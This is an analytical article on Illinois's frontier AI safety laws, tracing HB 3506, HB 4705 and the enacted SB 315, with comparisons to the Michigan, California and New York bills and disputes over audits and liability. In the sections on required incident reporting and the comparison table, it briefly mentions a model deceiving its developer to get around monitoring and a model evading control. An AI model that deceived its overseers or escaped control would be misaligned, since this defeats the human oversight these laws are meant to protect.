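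The online tracker PRIA, however, labels the bill "Passed" on its *Artificial Intelligence Safety* page and reports a total of 14 votes to 8. It reaches that total by adding a 7-4 vote on Amendment 1 to the 7-4 vote on the bill, both from the same committee meeting. The amendment vote may not have been counted separately, since the Illinois General Assembly's *House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee Hearing Details* (2025) page lists the adoption of the amendment as a voice vote.

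### A near copy in Michigan

On June 24, 2025, ten weeks after HB 3506 stalled, Representative Sarah Lightner introduced a very similar bill in Michigan. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) closely follows Amendment 1 rather than the text Didech first filed. It includes the same three ways a critical risk can arise, the same $5 million and $100 million conditions, and a protocol with the same 12 items in the same order. The reporting period is also the same, from 120 to 30 days before publication.

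Lightner's bill differs mostly on enforcement. Its $1 million maximum penalty applies to each violation, while the Illinois text does not specify this. The whistleblower section in Lightner's bill is much weaker. An employee would have only 90 days to sue and would need clear and convincing evidence that they were about to make a protected report. A developer that broke the section would face a fine of at most $500.

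The Michigan bill's wording is too close to the Illinois amendment's to be a coincidence. Either Michigan's drafters worked from the amendment or both states used a common model, perhaps from an advocacy group, but neither bill identifies a source. That July, Phillips-Robins and Singer compared the Michigan bill with the leading proposals in California and New York and found that only Michigan's required a yearly third-party audit. Didech's bill had included such a requirement since February.

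Lightner is a Republican, and her bill had support from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025). Three months earlier, every Republican on Didech's committee had voted against almost the same rules for developers.

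## The second attempt and the 2026 law

HB 3506 was still in the Rules Committee when Didech filed a second frontier AI bill, HB 4705, on January 29, 2026. The new bill combined rules for the most powerful models with rules to protect children who use chatbots. It stalled too, but much of its wording reached the governor that summer in a Senate bill, SB 315.

### HB 4705

HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would also have applied to chatbot companies with at least $25 million in annual revenue if their product had a million monthly users and minors were likely to use it. Both kinds of company would have had to publish a safety plan, follow it, and tell the attorney general about serious incidents within 15 days.

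The bill required a chatbot company's plan to address the risk that its product would talk to a child in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, self-harm or severe emotional distress if a person did it. But the bill defined this risk as one that arises when a frontier developer's model runs in that developer's own chatbot. A company that built a chatbot on someone else's model would therefore have had to plan for a risk that its product could not pose under the bill's definition. An amendment could easily have fixed this.

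The bill was much stricter on frontier developers than HB 3506 in one respect. It would have prohibited a large frontier developer from using or deploying a model if doing so "would pose unreasonable catastrophic risk." HB 3506 had mostly held companies to their own promises, but this rule would have applied regardless of what a company had promised. The bill did not define "unreasonable," so a court would probably have had to interpret the word after the attorney general sued.

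The bill went to the Judiciary–Civil Committee on March 4. The House re-referred it to the Rules Committee on March 27, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026). Ten more representatives became cosponsors on May 8, three days before the bill's main ideas reappeared in the Senate.

### A rival bill to limit liability

Six days after Didech filed HB 4705, Senator Bill Cunningham, also a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have shielded a developer from liability if its model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol before release, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

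That last condition left out negligence, the usual basis for suing a company over an accident. If a developer's protocol carelessly omitted an obvious test, and the model then helped someone release a pathogen, the victims would probably have had no claim against the developer. HB 3506, by contrast, had listed factors for courts to weigh in negligence cases.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, which its rival Anthropic called a "get-out-of-jail-free card," according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which appears to have been the Senate version of HB 4705. Two law professors who spoke to Munis criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent or recklessness is not the common standard for companies doing highly dangerous things, and Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible."

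A month later OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told the Senate in written testimony that OpenAI did not support the liability protection, and that some people had taken its silence on that provision for an endorsement. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company had seen "which way the wind is blowing." *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprinted the newsletter's account for readers in Springfield.

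Niedermeyer's explanation is hard to accept. SB 3444 did not require any developer to publish anything. The protocol and the report were only conditions for the liability protection, so without that protection the bill would have done almost nothing. An OpenAI spokesperson had also told Wired in April that the company supported the bill's approach.

### How SB 315 passed

Senate President Don Harmon had filed SB 315 in January 2025 as a shell bill. The "TECH" in its short title, "BUSINESS-TECH," almost certainly refers to a technical change rather than technology. The bill sat idle from April 2025 until May 2026. On May 11, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Libertyville, filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which replaced the whole text with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

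The Senate passed SB 315 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Pritzker signed it in Chicago on July 6. The final vote came 16 days after the first version of the text appeared.

Didech's formal role was brief. Speaker Welch took up the bill when it reached the House on May 21 and handed it to Didech the same day. The Executive Committee approved it 12-0 on May 26. After the floor vote, Didech filed a motion to reconsider, which can hold a bill in the chamber, and withdrew it two days later. The House did not change the bill, so its final wording came from four amendments Edly-Allen had filed in the Senate.

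Requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans also influenced those amendments, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). A working group of House members looked into whether any firms could carry out the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of the bill.

Didech probably contributed more through his earlier bills. He had proposed yearly audits in February 2025, and HB 4705 defined catastrophic risk in almost the same words as the law. But legislators modeled SB 315 on two laws from late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the definition very likely came from California. New York's bill also included audits at first, but industry opposition got them removed, according to the Transformer report that Miller reprinted.

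Republicans Norine Hammond and Jeff Keicher, who had both voted against HB 3506 in committee, cosponsored SB 315, as did the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie. The two AI companies' support probably made this easier. It may also have helped that SB 315 left out the chatbot rules and the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk.

### What the law requires

Most of the duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

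From January 1, 2028, such a company must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company reduces that risk, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. As in HB 3506, the company chooses the thresholds. It can also loosen them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

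Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller company's report contains mainly basic product information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models.

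Developers must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

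Under the law, developers must report the theft of a frontier model only if it results in death or bodily injury, even though a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt. HB 4705 would have required them to report the theft itself. The law also exempts individual incident reports from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so the public will not see them. The agency will publish anonymized totals each year, starting by January 2029.

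The yearly audits also begin in 2028. An outside firm must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, and must examine the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

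According to the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine under the act. The act creates no new right for victims to sue, though they keep any claims they have under other laws.

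The law bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on safety incidents and report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates. SB 315 also gives other staff some protection by amending the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover reports of violations. Cities and counties with home rule powers cannot regulate frontier models themselves, which fits Didech's objection to a patchwork of local betting taxes.

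The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its property damage threshold is $1 billion. A news report, Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), incorrectly gave the date as January 1, 2028 and the threshold as $1 million. Only some duties start in 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also notes. The rules on incidents, transparency reports and whistleblowers apply from January 1, 2027. From then, a large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement about its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs, before it can operate a frontier model in Illinois.

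### Compared with Didech's own bills

| | HB 3506, Amendment 1 | HB 4705 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that spent $100 million on computing in 12 months and made a model costing at least $5 million | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue; chatbot companies with at least $25 million | Mainly frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
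| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| A model evading control | Only in the testing duties | A route to catastrophic risk | A route to catastrophic risk |
| Cyberattacks | A route on their own | Only without meaningful human oversight | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Releasing a dangerous model | No direct ban | Banned if the risk is "unreasonable" | No ban |
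| Yearly audit report | Developer publishes it within 90 days | Developer keeps it; attorney general may inspect it | Developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million per violation; $50,000 for chatbot companies | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Evading control is included again, which closes the gap that Amendment 1 opened in HB 3506. A disaster that an escaped model causes by accident now counts.

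The rule on cyberattacks is weaker. A criminal who directs a model through an attack on a power grid is providing human oversight, so a company could apparently leave that scenario out of its framework, though it may well plan for such attacks anyway. HB 3506 would have covered the scenario if the developer had made the attack substantially easier.

SB 315 has much better rules than HB 3506 on who can be an auditor, but it gives the attorney general less access. Both of Didech's bills let that office see the full audit report on request, while the law guarantees it only the redacted version. SB 315 also dropped the instruction that auditors list any passages too vague to check.

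### The dispute over audits

The audits are the main difference between Illinois's law and those of the two earlier states. Dougherty reported that New York requires a single audit, when a company first becomes large enough for the state's law to apply. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York requires none. The law firm is probably right, since Transformer reported that New York removed the requirement.

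The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained on May 13 that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Amendments the next week added the rules on competence and conflicts of interest. They did not satisfy TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on May 20 that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

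Didech answered that there were enough capable firms, because both small specialist companies and the large international accounting firms could do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). He may be right, but Linero was asking what standard those firms would apply. The law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," which are well developed for financial accounts but much less so for AI safety. Two competent auditors could read the same loose promise differently. The provision on vague passages would have helped, and it is a pity that the final text left it out.

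Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, supported the audits but pointed out that they check only whether a company followed its framework. A company with an inadequate framework can follow it perfectly, pass the audit and still release something dangerous. Wisor told Dougherty that the next step should be more outside evaluation of the risks and of whether models are ready for release. The ban in HB 4705 would have addressed part of this problem, though the bill's audits would also have tested only compliance.

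Startups objected for a different reason. Jeremy Kudon, who leads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The cost would favor the largest companies, which can easily absorb it. But the law requires no audit below $500 million in revenue, and a firm with no lawyers is very unlikely to have that much.

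Kudon made a better argument about the definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing used to train the original model as well as any later fine-tuning. A small company that adapts a large open model might therefore qualify as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not face the act's fines. Kudon also expected the $500 million threshold to cover more companies as the industry grows. HB 4705 would have let the attorney general update such definitions by rule, but under SB 315 the emergency management agency can only recommend changes to the legislature.

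### Didech's case for the law

On the House floor on May 27, Didech said that AI could drastically improve people's lives, but only if companies develop and deploy it responsibly. At the signing in Chicago on July 6, he said that the government had built safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel so that people could trust them, rather than banning them or taking "a hands-off approach."

The comparison is sensible as a general argument, but it overstates how strict SB 315 is. An airliner needs government approval before it carries passengers, and a car has to meet safety standards that its manufacturer did not write. SB 315 is closer to the laws that make public companies disclose their finances and hire auditors.

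Didech also argued that the dangers were not theoretical. He cited "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water and drainage utility in which people used AI systems. He did not identify either incident. He may have meant an April 2025 shooting that led to an investigation of OpenAI (Faegre Drinker, 2026). OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources. It is unclear which utility he meant.

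These were odd examples for this law. A shooting by a person who had talked to a chatbot does not fall under any of its categories of catastrophic risk, however many people die. An attack on a water utility would count only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Didech's third example was Mythos, a model Anthropic had declined to release to the public because of its hacking ability. This fits better, although Anthropic made the decision voluntarily and SB 315 would not have required it.

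He named medical care and education as the next areas where legislators should examine AI's risks. No AI bill or major statement from Didech seems to have made the news since the signing. The state has continued to work on AI policy without him. Pritzker set up an AI cabinet in September to explore new policies, according to Szalinski (2026), in *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation*. HB 4705, which contains chatbot rules, will expire in January 2027.

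### The threat from Washington

Didech would have preferred a federal law, but neither he nor Edly-Allen wanted to wait for one. "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," Edly-Allen said at the signing. Legislators estimated that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, enough for similar laws in the three states to work as a national standard. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued in May that opponents of regulation had blocked federal action and got state laws like SB 315 instead.

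*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) noted that the Trump administration strongly opposed such laws. President Trump had already issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI. An order cannot repeal a state law, but in the spring of 2026 the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, arguing that its AI law was unconstitutional. No similar suit against Illinois appears to have followed.

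Congress could do more damage, since a federal statute can override state law. In June, Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would place some limits on state AI laws in exchange for protections for children and against deepfakes, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of the incoming Congress. Pritzker included AI safety in a 200-point agenda he proposed to the new Congress, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026). Industry representatives also want a federal law, but mainly to stop states from adopting different rules, according to WTTW News' *With New Democratic Congress Incoming, Pritzker Calls for Federal AI Regulations* (2026).

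SB 315 lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if the emergency management agency finds the two equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must include independent audits at least as demanding as the state's. If a federal law had weaker audits, developers would have to follow both laws unless Congress explicitly overrode the states.
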